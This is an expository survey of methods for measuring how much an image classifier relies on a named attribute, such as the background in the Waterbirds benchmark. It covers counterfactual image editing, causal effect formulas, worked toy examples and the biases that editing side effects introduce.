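# Measuring How Much an Image Classifier Relies on a Named Attribute

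## What it means for a classifier to rely on an attribute

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Developers train it on labeled pictures, then check its accuracy, the share of new pictures it labels correctly. High accuracy does not show which properties of a picture produced the answer. Attribute reliance is the degree to which the classifier's answer depends on one particular property. Researchers measure it because accurate classifiers often depend on properties that have no bearing on the correct label.

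A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to what the label means. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) give examples in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. In ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, most pictures of the tench show someone holding the fish. Networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trace many of these correlations to the way people select data, which makes some combinations of class and surroundings common and others rare.

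A named attribute is a property that a person can state in words and mark as present or absent in each image, such as "water background". The attribute must be specified before reliance on it can be measured, so finding attributes that nobody has thought of is a different problem.

### The Waterbirds benchmark

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the usual test bed, Waterbirds, from two older photograph collections (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They cut birds out of photographs that came with pixel-level outlines and pasted them onto photographs of land or water. The water backgrounds show ocean or a natural lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so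 the bird's shape is a core feature, meaning a property that defines the class, and the background is the named attribute.

In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. A group is all the images that share one class label and one attribute value, so class and background together give four groups. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. An image is aligned if its background is the usual one for its class, and conflicting otherwise. The training set has 240 conflicting images. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class on each background, so the background does not predict the class.

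Standard training on Waterbirds still produces a classifier whose accuracy differs widely between groups. Roder and Schweighofer measured 93.6% accuracy over the whole test set but 74.9% in the group with the lowest accuracy. They also tested Qwen3-VL, a large general-purpose model that takes images and text, without training it on Waterbirds. The prompt included an instruction to ignore the background, but accuracy in the model's weakest group was still only 70.6%. These shortfalls give reason to suspect that the models rely on the background, but they don't measure that reliance, because a group can be hard for other reasons. For example, the trained classifier may do poorly on its weakest group because that group has only 56 training pictures.

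### Reliance as the effect of an intervention

A classifier relies on an attribute to the degree that its predictions would change if the attribute changed and nothing else did. For example, we can test whether a classifier relies on the background by replacing the sea in a picture of a gull with forest and leaving the gull unchanged. The edited copy is called a counterfactual image. If the classifier still predicts "waterbird", and its predictions also stay the same for many other pictures edited this way, it does not rely on the background, no matter how many of its training images showed the sea.

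Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this idea into a formula. For the background in Waterbirds it reads:

effect = E[ f(X) | do(A = water) ] − E[ f(X) | do(A = land) ]

Here X is a picture, f(X) is the classifier's output for it (say, the probability it gives to "waterbird"), A is the attribute, and E is the average over pictures. The "do" notation comes from the theory of causation and means that we set the background to water in every picture, including those of landbirds, before measuring the output. Without the "do", the first term would be the average over pictures that already have water in them. Most of those show waterbirds, so the average would be high even for a classifier that used only the bird. Researchers running medical trials estimate the same quantity, called the average treatment effect, and assign the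 drug themselves for the same reason.

Goyal and colleagues illustrate the difference between correlation and reliance with street scenes. Cars and bicycles often appear together, so pictures with cars tend to get a high score for "bicycle". If editing out the cars barely changes that score, the classifier relies little on cars when scoring bicycles, despite the correlation.

The measured effect depends on whether the output f is a probability or a final label. If the probability of "waterbird" falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the score changes but the label does not. Opposite effects can also cancel in the average. If water raised the score for half the pictures and lowered it by as much for the other half, the effect would be zero even though the classifier depends on the background in every picture. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) uses a stricter standard, under which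 a classifier passes only if its output is the same for any two pictures that differ by an intervention on the attribute. Both the formula and this standard assume that one can change the attribute on its own. Goyal and colleagues flag this assumption, which fails where attributes exclude each other.

### Correlated, encoded, used

Discussions of spurious features tend to conflate three claims: that the attribute correlates with the label, that the network encodes the attribute, and that the network uses it to make predictions. Only the third is a claim about reliance.

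Correlation between an attribute and the label is a property of the dataset, not of any classifier. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, point out that earlier evaluations often used models trained on datasets such as Waterbirds and treated the co-occurrence of label and attribute as a proxy for what the model relied on. Goyal and colleagues show that a classifier need not rely on a correlated attribute. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Given enough training data, the network's answer did not change when they changed a bar's colour, so the effect of colour was zero. TCAV, an interpretability method that works from correlations, still gave colour an importance score of 1.0. They think this was probably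 because colour was so closely correlated with the class.

Even when a classifier comes to rely on an attribute, the attribute's correlation with the class in the training data does not determine how much the classifier relies on it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same Waterbirds images under eight combinations of training settings, and accuracy on the worst-performing group ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%. A classifier that learned to use water in training will also still use it in the balanced test set, where the background has no correlation with the class.

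A network encodes an attribute if one can recover the attribute from the network's activations, the numbers its inner layers compute on the way to an answer. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small extra classifier trained to predict the attribute from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that it may be left over from earlier processing and that later layers may not use it.

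That a classifier encodes an attribute proves little about whether it relies on it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) probed untrained networks and could decode an object's colour perfectly. With pictures of a large letter built out of small copies of another letter, they recovered either letter more than 60% of the time in one network, where guessing would give 4.3%. When they trained networks on one property, the properties irrelevant to the task became harder to decode, but decoding accuracy stayed above chance. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports something similar for spurious features, which persisted in the networks' representations after the networks had learned the core feature well.

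Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. The network turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, which its last layer weights to produce a score for each class. After standard training, accuracy in the weakest group was 74.9%. They then replaced only the last layer, fitting a new one on a few hundred images drawn equally from the four groups, and accuracy in the weakest group rose to 92.9%. Both versions compute exactly the same 2,048 numbers for any picture, so a probe on those numbers must give the same result for both. Yet the two classifiers treat waterbirds in forests very differently, because retraining changed how the last layer uses the numbers. Average accuracy, weighted to match the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, since the background is a helpful cue as long as its correlation with the type of bird holds.

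The same paper also reports something close to an intervention, which tested a network on its usual pictures and then on the same birds against a plain grey background. Accuracy in the weakest group rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. The network had learned to recognise the birds well, but the usual backgrounds were overriding this.

### What the name covers

The attribute "water background" is less definite than it sounds. Water reflects light upwards, so a gull photographed over a lake may have a bluish sheen on its belly, and it is unclear whether that sheen counts as part of the background.

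Roder and Schweighofer settle this with a mask that assigns every pixel either to the bird or to the background. Under that rule the sheen is part of the bird, so replacing the background leaves it in place. One could also reasonably define the attribute as the presence of water, in which case an edit should remove all its visible traces. Suppose that a classifier's answer would change on 20 of every 100 pictures if every trace of water disappeared, and that on 5 of those 20 the decisive trace is the sheen. Replacing only the background would then change 15 answers, and removing every trace would change 20. Both counts are correct, but they measure reliance on two different attributes, so neither is the "real" reliance on water.

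The measured effect also depends on what replaces the water. In Waterbirds the alternative is forest, so an effect of the background could come from the classifier treating water as a sign of waterbirds, forest as a sign of landbirds, or both. Replacing the water with grey can give a different answer. On ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, Kirichenko and colleagues found that one classifier was right 92% of the time for objects on black and 86% for objects on randomly chosen backgrounds. Removing a cue is milder than replacing it with a misleading one. A blank area isn't always neutral, though. In another test, they blacked out the half of the picture that held a spurious handwritten 0 or 1, and noted that the empty area may itself look more like a 1, which has fewer white pixels.

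Sometimes the first name given to an attribute is too broad. Li and colleagues built a software agent that proposes an attribute, generates pictures with and without it, and compares the classifier's scores. In one run, the agent concluded that a teddy bear detector favoured "educational settings". But the generated pictures with the highest scores showed a child interacting directly with the bear, whether or not the setting was a classroom, and the agent narrowed its description accordingly. A measurement of reliance on "educational settings" would have been an imprecise measure of the effect of that interaction. So a figure for reliance needs to come with the rule that decides what counts as the attribute and with the value that replaced it.

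### A toy classifier

A hypothetical classifier whose reliance is known exactly can help show what a metric measures. This one sorts waterbirds from landbirds. On a share r = 0.20 of images, it answers by the background alone, "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land. On the rest, it ignores the background and recognises the bird with accuracy c = 0.90.

On aligned images the background always points to the right class, so the background share is all correct:

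accuracy on aligned images = r + (1 − r) × c = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.92

On conflicting images the background always points to the wrong class, and the same share is all wrong:

accuracy on conflicting images = (1 − r) × c = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

The difference, 0.20, is the group gap. If every background in the aligned images is swapped with a perfect edit that alters nothing else, accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.72. This counterfactual accuracy drop is also 0.20, and both figures equal r. The effect in the formula also equals r if f is 1 for the label "waterbird" and 0 otherwise, because setting every background to water rather than land changes the answer from "landbird" to "waterbird" on exactly a fifth of the images and does not change it on the others.

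The drop in accuracy correctly measures the classifier's reliance on the attribute because every edited image was originally aligned. If half of them had been conflicting, the edit would have corrected as many answers as it made wrong, and average accuracy would not have changed.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to r. On new images with the same 95% alignment as the training set, the toy scores 0.91, slightly above the 0.90 of a classifier that always uses the bird. Raw correlation between the output and the background is also a poor guide. With equal numbers of the two classes and 95% alignment, the classifier that always uses the bird returns "waterbird" for 86% of the pictures with water and 14% of those with land, even though its reliance on the background is zero.

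Researchers use four kinds of metric. Counterfactual editing changes the attribute in each image and measures the drop in accuracy. Group comparison compares accuracy between groups of unedited images. Spuriosity ranking orders the images of a class by how strongly the attribute is present and compares accuracy at the two ends. A test of conditional dependence checks whether the prediction still varies with the attribute among images of the same true class.

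All of them work more easily in the toy than on real data, because the toy's background share is a random sample of images, its birds are equally recognisable on water and on land, and its edit is perfect. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used a different simplified model, in which groups differed only in class and attribute, and warned that real groups can differ in other ways, such as how many of their labels are wrong. Real networks also probably don't switch between bird and background as the toy does. Kirichenko and colleagues found that on Waterbirds the score for a whole picture is close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which would make the background decisive mainly for birds that are hard to recognise. Later sections change one assumption of the toy at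 a time.

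## Measuring reliance by editing images

In counterfactual editing, the researcher applies the definition of reliance directly by editing the attribute in an image and running the classifier on both the original and the edited, or counterfactual, copy. The two images form a pair.

### Making a pair

The source images should be new to the classifier, because it may have memorised its training images and classify them correctly whatever the background. They should also include images that it gets wrong. If it classifies every image correctly before the edit, the edit can only lower accuracy, and any random disturbance it causes will count as reliance.

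The edit has to change only one thing. Researchers who build many edited pairs now have a language model write the instructions for an image editor, and their prompts are a fair guide to what a good instruction contains. Under the prompt in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), the model may change only one object or attribute per edit, must name what is currently in the picture, and may not choose details too small to see. In *VisualFLIP* (2026), a model writes an editing plan, then shortens it to one or two sentences that cover both the change and what must stay the same. The model rejects the picture if no minimal edit exists.

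A person or a program then has to check that each edit worked. *What Changed?* (2025) presents a tool that detects the differences between an original and its copy and judges whether each one fits the instruction. The share of pairs that pass varies a lot, probably with the strictness of the check. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, the editor succeeded on 4,396 of 5,079 attempts, or 86.6%. For *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a language model rejected copies with warped objects, implausible lighting or changes outside the relevant region, leaving about 700 of 2,000 candidates. A strict check gives cleaner pairs, but the images that pass are the ones that are easy to edit, and the classifier may rely on the attribute more or less in those images than in the rest.

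Finally, the researcher runs the classifier on both versions and records the label and class probabilities for each. Both versions need the same resizing and cropping, since editors often return an image of a different size. The next section covers subtler traces that editors leave, which placebo edits can measure.

### Four numbers from the same pairs

Let x be an original picture, x′ its edited copy, y the true class and n the number of pairs. Σ means "add up over all pairs". The counterfactual accuracy drop is

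drop = (1/n) × Σ [ right(x) − right(x′) ]

where right(x) is 1 if the classifier labels x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The flip rate ignores the true class and counts changed labels:

flip rate = (1/n) × Σ [ 1 if label(x) ≠ label(x′), otherwise 0 ]

The mean change in class probability also registers changes too small to alter the label:

mean change = (1/n) × Σ [ p(y | x) − p(y | x′) ]

where p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The causal concept effect, which the previous section defined as a difference between two averages, becomes an average of differences once the pictures come in pairs:

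effect = (1/n) × Σ [ f(x, water) − f(x, land) ]

Here f(x, water) is the classifier's output, such as the probability of "waterbird", for picture x with water behind the bird. That picture is the original if it already shows water, and the edited copy otherwise.

These measures can differ even in sign on the same pictures. Suppose a classifier gives a gull over the sea a "waterbird" probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.80 when forest replaces the sea. It gives a sparrow in front of a lake 0.60, which falls to 0.30 when forest replaces the lake. The gull's label stays right and the sparrow's goes from wrong to right, so the accuracy drop is −0.5 and the flip rate is 0.5. The true-class probability falls by 0.15 for the gull and rises by 0.30 for the sparrow, so the mean change is −0.075, counting falls as positive. The causal concept effect is 0.225, because water raised the "waterbird" probability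 in both pictures. This measure always subtracts the land value from the water value, while the accuracy drop and the mean change subtract the edited copy's value from the original's.

Goyal and colleagues extend the formula to attributes with more than two values by comparing the picture's original value with each of the others and averaging the results. They tested this on handwritten digits in 13 colours, where each digit had a typical colour, and averaged the absolute change in probability over the ten digit classes. This average can't exceed 0.2, because moving all the probability from one digit to another changes only two of the ten probabilities, each by 1. The measured effect of colour ranged from 0.058 to 0.094, which is 29% to 47% of the maximum. An effect size of this kind is hard to interpret unless the report also gives its maximum.

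### Why opposite changes cancel

The toy classifier from the previous section uses only the background on 20% of images and recognises the bird with 90% accuracy on the rest. If we swap the backgrounds of 100 aligned and 100 conflicting images with a perfect edit, we get the following results for the pairs.

| Outcome of the pair | Aligned images | Conflicting images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
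| Right before, right after | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Right before, wrong after | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong before, right after | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong before, wrong after | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Accuracy drop | 20 points | −20 points | 0 points |
| Flip rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The accuracy drop over all 200 images is zero, even though the classifier uses the background a fifth of the time. The flip rate is 20% in every column because it counts changes from wrong to right as well as changes from right to wrong.

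The overall accuracy drop therefore depends on the mix of images. The same toy classifier would lose 18 points on a test set that was 95% aligned and nothing on a balanced one. Reporting the change in accuracy separately for aligned and conflicting images removes this problem and also provides a check on the experiment. If the edit is perfect and the birds are equally recognisable in both sets, the loss on aligned images should match the gain on conflicting ones. If it doesn't, the birds differ or the edit worked better on one set.

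The flip rate has a different weakness because it counts labels that change for no systematic reason. With more than two classes, it also counts changes from one wrong label to another. It therefore makes sense to report the flip rate alongside the accuracy drop, with the direction of the flips.

### Adding the attribute and removing it

Adding water to pictures without it and removing water from pictures with it can give different estimates of reliance. One reason is that the two edits start from different pictures. In Waterbirds, nearly all the pictures without water show landbirds, and nearly all those with water show waterbirds.

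A second reason is that the presence of a cue may be stronger evidence than its absence. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, study a case where this probably matters. Some collections of skin photographs show large colourful patches next to harmless moles (nevi). They trained networks to tell nevi from melanoma, a skin cancer, on data in which half of the nevi had such patches. As a simplified example, if no melanoma has a patch and 200 training pictures are split equally between the classes, 50 nevi have a patch, while 50 nevi and 100 melanomas have none. A picture with a patch is always a nevus, but a picture without one is a melanoma only two times in three. Adding a patch to a melanoma therefore gives the network conclusive evidence for the wrong answer, while erasing the patch from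 a nevus gives it only weak evidence, which the look of the mole can easily outweigh.

Penzel and Denzler only blended patches into melanoma images, and three of the four network designs then, on average, classified the melanomas as harmless. Someone who had only erased patches from nevi might have concluded that the same networks hardly used them. A full report gives four figures, one for adding the attribute and one for removing it in each of the two classes.

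### Ways of making the edit

The simplest edit is to cover a region with a flat colour or have a model fill it with plausible content (inpainting). This works for removing things and requires little more than the region's location. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reverses the usual test by removing the object and keeping its surroundings. LLaVA-1.6-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, still reported the missing object in 64.8% of inpainted pictures and in 61.2% of pictures that showed only the background. This is strong evidence that the surroundings alone can produce the answer, but it doesn't show how much they contribute when the object is present.

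Pasting the object onto another background changes the whole setting at once, so the measured reliance depends on the new setting. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tests a classifier built from an image generator, which picks the class name that lets the generator reconstruct the picture with the least error. Its accuracy was 91.4% on the original pictures, 76.8% when the colour of the background changed, 72.4% when the texture changed, and 81.3% when the background was removed. Its reliance on background could therefore be reported as a drop of 10, 15 or 19 points. OpenCLIP, a more conventional model that matches pictures to captions, lost only about 2 points under background changes. The generator-based classifier is plausibly more sensitive because it sums its error over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh the object.

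Pasting also lets researchers build pictures for which they know an object's true effect on a classifier. Goyal and colleagues pasted one object, always at the same size and place, into pictures of bathrooms and showers. In one data set, it appeared in 99% of the bathroom pictures and 1% of the shower pictures. By adding or deleting the object exactly, they calculated that its effect on the trained classifier's "bathroom" probability was 0.694. Comparing unedited pictures with and without the object gave 0.841, because that comparison also includes the real difference between bathrooms and showers. When 60% of bathrooms and 40% of showers had the object, the true effect was 0.13 and the unedited comparison gave 0.23. They also found that a network ignored the object if the two classes were easy to tell apart, even though the object was just as predictive.

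Cutting and pasting cannot change someone's age or the colour of a cat's fur, so researchers turned to generative models with attribute controls to make these changes. Such a model learns from labelled pictures to build an image from a list of attribute values and a set of numbers that captures everything else. Changing one attribute value while keeping the numbers fixed gives the counterfactual.

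Goyal and colleagues tested whether a model of this type could recover the known effect of the pasted object, which was 0.694. The estimate was 0.651 when the model generated both images in each pair from scratch, but only 0.345 when it edited existing images. They also warn that the generator can learn the correlation under study, for example by drawing cars when asked for bicycles.

Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, applied the approach to CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "black hair" and "pale skin". The classifier they tested predicts whether a face is labeled "attractive". An encoder turns each photograph into numbers, and a generator rebuilds the face from those numbers and the attribute list. The rebuilt face is never a perfect copy, so they compared each edited face with the rebuilt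 original rather than with the photograph. They sampled 10,000 test faces and, for each attribute, edited only the faces that lacked it, so they measured the effect of adding the attribute.

Their measure keeps the direction of the flips:

bias = share of faces that go from "not attractive" to "attractive" − share that go the other way

The bias runs from −1 to 1. Giving faces black hair flipped 10.3% of the labels, with a bias of 0.018. Giving them both black hair and pale skin flipped 18.0%, and 94% of those flips were towards "attractive", for a bias of 0.158. Brightening the photographs flipped 19.2%, but almost equally in both directions, so the bias was −0.001. By flip rate, the classifier depends on brightness about as much as on hair and skin colour, but by bias it doesn't depend on brightness at all. The measures differ because brightness affects many individual decisions but favours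 neither label. The bias figures for pale skin all come from edits that also changed the hair. In a separate analysis, Dash and colleagues scored each attribute by the effect of changing it, and pale skin pushed the classifier towards "attractive" more than any other attribute they scored.

Dash and colleagues also depart from the definition of reliance used so far. When they edit one attribute, they also change any attributes it causes. For example, they turn the hair grey when they make a face older, because they consider an old face with young hair unrealistic. The measured effect of age therefore includes the effect of grey hair, and it can be much larger than the effect of age with hair colour held fixed.

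Models with attribute controls need a labelled data set for every attribute, whereas text-instructed diffusion editing lets the researcher describe the change in words. An early system, *LANCE* (2023), had a language model alter the description of a photograph and a diffusion model edit the photograph to match. However, *Causal-Adapter* (2025) tested an editing technique of that generation and found that results varied strongly with the wording and that edits often changed the background or unrelated attributes. The software agent that Li and colleagues built is instructed to avoid words like "remove" and to ask for a replacement instead. Newer editors may be more dependable. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) compared two of them, FLUX.1 Kontext Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and found that the choice between them affected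 the final scores only a little, and less than the quality of the language model that wrote the instructions.

### Edits of gradually increasing strength

A pair compares only two states of the attribute. Penzel and Denzler instead make a series of edits of increasing strength and follow the classifier's output along the series. They use a text-instructed diffusion editor, which produces a picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step the editor estimates the noise twice, with the instruction and without it, and combines the two:

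noise estimate = e(without) + s × [ e(with) − e(without) ]

A higher guidance scale, s, pushes the picture further towards the instruction. In their main example, they told the editor to turn a dog's fur black and raised s from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which gave 92 versions of the same dog.

To turn the resulting curve into one number they use the expected property gradient magnitude. With k versions of the picture it is

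score = (1/k) × Σ | slope of the output at version j |

where the slope is the change in output per step, estimated from neighbouring versions. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by one percentage point per step on average.

With only two versions, both slopes equal the difference between the two outputs, so the score is |f(x₁) − f(x₀)|, the absolute value of one picture's contribution to the causal concept effect. If the attribute changes the output in the same direction for every picture, the average score over pictures equals the size of the causal concept effect. If it raises the output for some pictures and lowers it for others, these changes offset each other in the causal concept effect but not in the average score.

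The score also detects effects that rise and then fall. In Penzel and Denzler's example, a classifier estimates a young person's age as their hair is edited from brown through grey to white. Grey hair may raise the estimate, but young people also dye their hair platinum blond, so white hair may bring it back down. Suppose the probability of "old" over five versions is 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Comparing only the first and last versions gives an effect of zero, but the slopes are 0.3, 0.3, 0, −0.3 and −0.3, and the score is 0.24.

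Random fluctuations in the output also produce steep slopes, so the method includes a permutation test. The test shuffles the outputs 10,000 times and recomputes the score each time. The original result is significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffled series give a score at least as extreme. This shows whether the output changes systematically with the edit, but not whether the effect is large.

In the first experiment, Penzel and Denzler trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. They trained one on ordinary pictures and deliberately made the other two rely on fur color, training one on dark cats and light dogs and the other on light cats and dark dogs. They then edited the fur and, separately, the background brightness in a picture of a dog.

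| Training pictures | Accuracy on dark cats and light dogs | Accuracy on light cats and dark dogs | Score for fur | Score for background | Did the fur edit flip the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.5% | 89.2% | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 93.9% | 45.8% | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | Yes |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 48.5% | 92.8% | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | Yes |

The scores for fur and background differ by a factor of at least 16. The scores for the two biased networks barely differ from the ordinary network's, even though only the biased networks changed their label. A steady rise in the probability of "cat" from 0 to just under 0.5 would average about 0.005 per step over 92 versions, so the ordinary network's score of 0.0099 suggests that its output went up and down. All six results were significant, including the score of 0.00006.

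Averaging the curves of ten pictures widened the gap. On light dogs, the ordinary network scored 0.0060 and the biased ones scored 0.0086 and 0.0089. On dark cats, the ordinary network scored 0.0064 and the biased ones scored 0.0121 and 0.0108. So the score does detect planted reliance, but one picture is a poor basis for comparing networks.

The second experiment trained eight network designs for 100 rounds on CelebA to tell young faces from old ones. After each round, Penzel and Denzler gradually turned one young person's hair grey in a photograph. In all eight designs, the edit affected networks pretrained on ImageNet more than networks that started from random values. For DenseNet121, the average score was 0.032 with pretraining and 0.003 without it, and the predicted label flipped at 86 of 101 checkpoints with pretraining and at 5 without it. The score also fluctuated between rounds,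 although both DenseNets labelled the unedited photograph correctly every time. A second young face gave scores close to zero for nearly every network. Penzel and Denzler suspect that visible make-up, which is associated with the "young" label in CelebA, influenced the networks more than the hair did.

For the skin lesions, they took ten melanomas and blended five different patches into each. Networks trained on data with patches scored between 0.0021 and 0.0053, and networks trained without them scored between 0.00001 and 0.0006. In a fourth experiment, they used unedited photographs of three toy animals on a turntable and measured how well CLIP, a model that matches images to text, matched each view to its description. The match varied significantly with the angle, but CLIP always picked the right animal.

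The score depends on the number of steps, so taking twice as many over the same range would roughly halve it. The guidance scale is a setting of the editor and doesn't measure how black the fur is. Penzel and Denzler found that the fur changed at different settings in different pictures, which blurs their averages. When they compare fur with background, they assume that equal settings edit both equally strongly, but nothing guarantees this. The editor handled backgrounds so badly that, for the ten-picture tests, they replaced it with simple darkening and brightening towards the edges of the picture. The factor of 16 is therefore less exact than it looks, although no background edit flipped an average prediction.

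### Vision-language models

Much of the work with text-instructed edits in 2025 and 2026 concerns vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. Many of these studies make edits that change the correct answer, so a model that uses the edited feature should change its answer too, and a flip rate that is too low indicates failure.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 197 image pairs in which the edit changes a familiar count, such as how many legs an animal has. The question stays the same, and the model must answer with a single numeral. Qwen-3B, a small model, answered correctly on 138 originals and 6 edited copies, a drop in accuracy of 67 percentage points. On 131 of the 138 pairs whose original it got right (95%), it repeated the old number after the edit. Accuracy fell sharply while the flip rate among those 138 pairs was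 only about 5%, because the edit changed the correct answer but usually not the model's. Rewording the question gave nearly the same result, 120 of 132. The model was evidently answering from what such animals usually look like.

That study tested a small model, but larger ones have related problems. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) tests 36 models, up to the largest available, on 1,507 edits of famous images, 148 of which are control edits that introduce no factual error. After an edit had removed a public figure from a well-known photograph, models still named that person in up to 72.7% of responses. That is the highest rate for any model, so it doesn't show how common the error typically is. Some of the same models could tell the replacement face from the original when they saw the faces alone. Telling a model the true event and date helped it spot the forgery only after the recognisable composition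 had been cropped away. The crop is a second intervention, and its effect suggests that the models rely on the composition.

Answers in words also need a different measure of change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes an object and compares the model's probabilities for all possible answers before and after, using the total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other answers. Removing the ducks from one picture gave a distance of 0.996 for the statement "Children running near ducks." This is one of several examples picked for their large shifts, not an average.

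When a model answers with a free-text explanation, another language model often has to judge whether the explanation changed appropriately after the edit. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits the features that a model cited as its reasons, and the judge works out the new scene from the editing instructions. If an edit failed, the model would wrongly appear to have ignored its own reasons, so the check on the edit has to come before the judging.

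Some designs are closer to the background test for classifiers because the edited attribute should make no difference. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changes only the face in real photographs, so clothes and surroundings can't explain differences in how a model treats demographic groups. The paper distinguishes the disparities it finds under this editing procedure from bias across natural photographs. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) has models choose between images, such as product photos, and repeatedly edits composition, lighting or background in response to feedback. Because this procedure searches for effective edits, it estimates how far such changes can shift a model's choice. A randomly chosen change in lighting or background would probably have a smaller effect on average.

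## How side effects of editing bias the measurement

The counterfactual accuracy drop equals reliance only if the edit changes the named attribute and nothing else. Image editors sometimes smudge the object, leave the old attribute in place or alter features not named in the instruction. Each error biases the drop, often in a predictable direction.

### Errors and their direction

The toy classifier uses only the background on 20% of images. A perfect background swap lowers its accuracy on aligned images from 0.92 to 0.72, so the correct drop is 0.20.

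An editor that rebuilds the whole picture can blur feathers or distort a beak even when the instruction concerns only the background. Suppose this damage lowers bird recognition from 0.90 to 0.85:

accuracy after the edit = 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68

drop = 0.92 − 0.68 = 0.24

The extra 0.04 comes from the editor, not from reliance on water. Damage from editing usually inflates the drop because it makes birds harder to recognise. An editor that sharpened a poor photograph would reduce the drop instead.

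Failed edits reduce the measured drop. If a harmless edit replaces the water in only 75% of the images, the classifier gives the same answers as before on the other 25%, and the drop is 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15. Damage and failed edits can also offset each other. An editor that damages every bird but replaces only 75% of the backgrounds leaves the accuracy at 0.68 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.73. The drop is then 0.19, close to the correct 0.20.

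An edit sometimes changes another attribute too, which can make the measured drop too large or too small. Replacing sea with forest might also turn a white gull brown. If brown gulls are harder to recognise and accuracy on the bird falls to 0.80, the drop is 0.28. If the edit instead removes reeds that hid part of the bird, and accuracy on the bird rises to 0.95, the drop is 0.16. These unintended changes are harder to spot than artefacts because the edited image can be a flawless picture of a brown gull.

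Discarding the bad edits creates a bias of its own. Suppose half of the images show birds in the open, where the classifier uses the background 10% of the time, and half show birds partly hidden by plants, where it does so 30% of the time. Overall reliance is still 0.20. If the editor succeeds on 90% of the open birds and 60% of the hidden ones, three quarters of the images survive, and the drop among them is

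(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.30) / 0.75 = 0.18

If the classifier used the background more often for the birds in the open, the same calculation would give 0.22. A researcher who records which kinds of image failed can undo this bias by weighting each kind by its share of the original set. Here that means averaging 0.10 and 0.30 with equal weight, which gives 0.20 again.

Random artefacts also inflate the flip rate. If they turn 4% of all answers from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right, accuracy does not change, but the flip rate in the toy example rises from 0.20 to 0.28.

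### How often editors change other attributes

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) ran into the problem of linked attributes when they tested a smile detector in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*. They trained the detector on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and trained a generator that builds a face from 128 numbers. For each attribute, such as heavy make-up, they found the direction in which those numbers differ between faces with the attribute and faces without it. Moving a face's numbers in that direction gradually adds the attribute, and moving them the opposite way removes it.

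The researchers tried to keep other attributes out of each direction. For example, the faces with and without make-up that they used to work out the make-up direction included equal shares of smiling people and of people labelled male. Even so, moving a face along that direction sometimes added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. The smile detector's output also changed, although the mouths looked nearly identical.

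Denton and colleagues note that when an edit changes the output a lot, the classifier may be responding to the attribute or to something else the edit altered. To separate these explanations, they propose showing people both pictures and asking whether they see a difference in some other attribute, such as hair. The average answer, computed in the same way as the classifier's sensitivity, measures the side effect. They left this study to future work and relied on their own inspection of the images. They also warn against inferring causes from the generator's edits. The generator makes hair greyer when it makes a face older, but this shows only that grey hair and age occur together in the training photographs.

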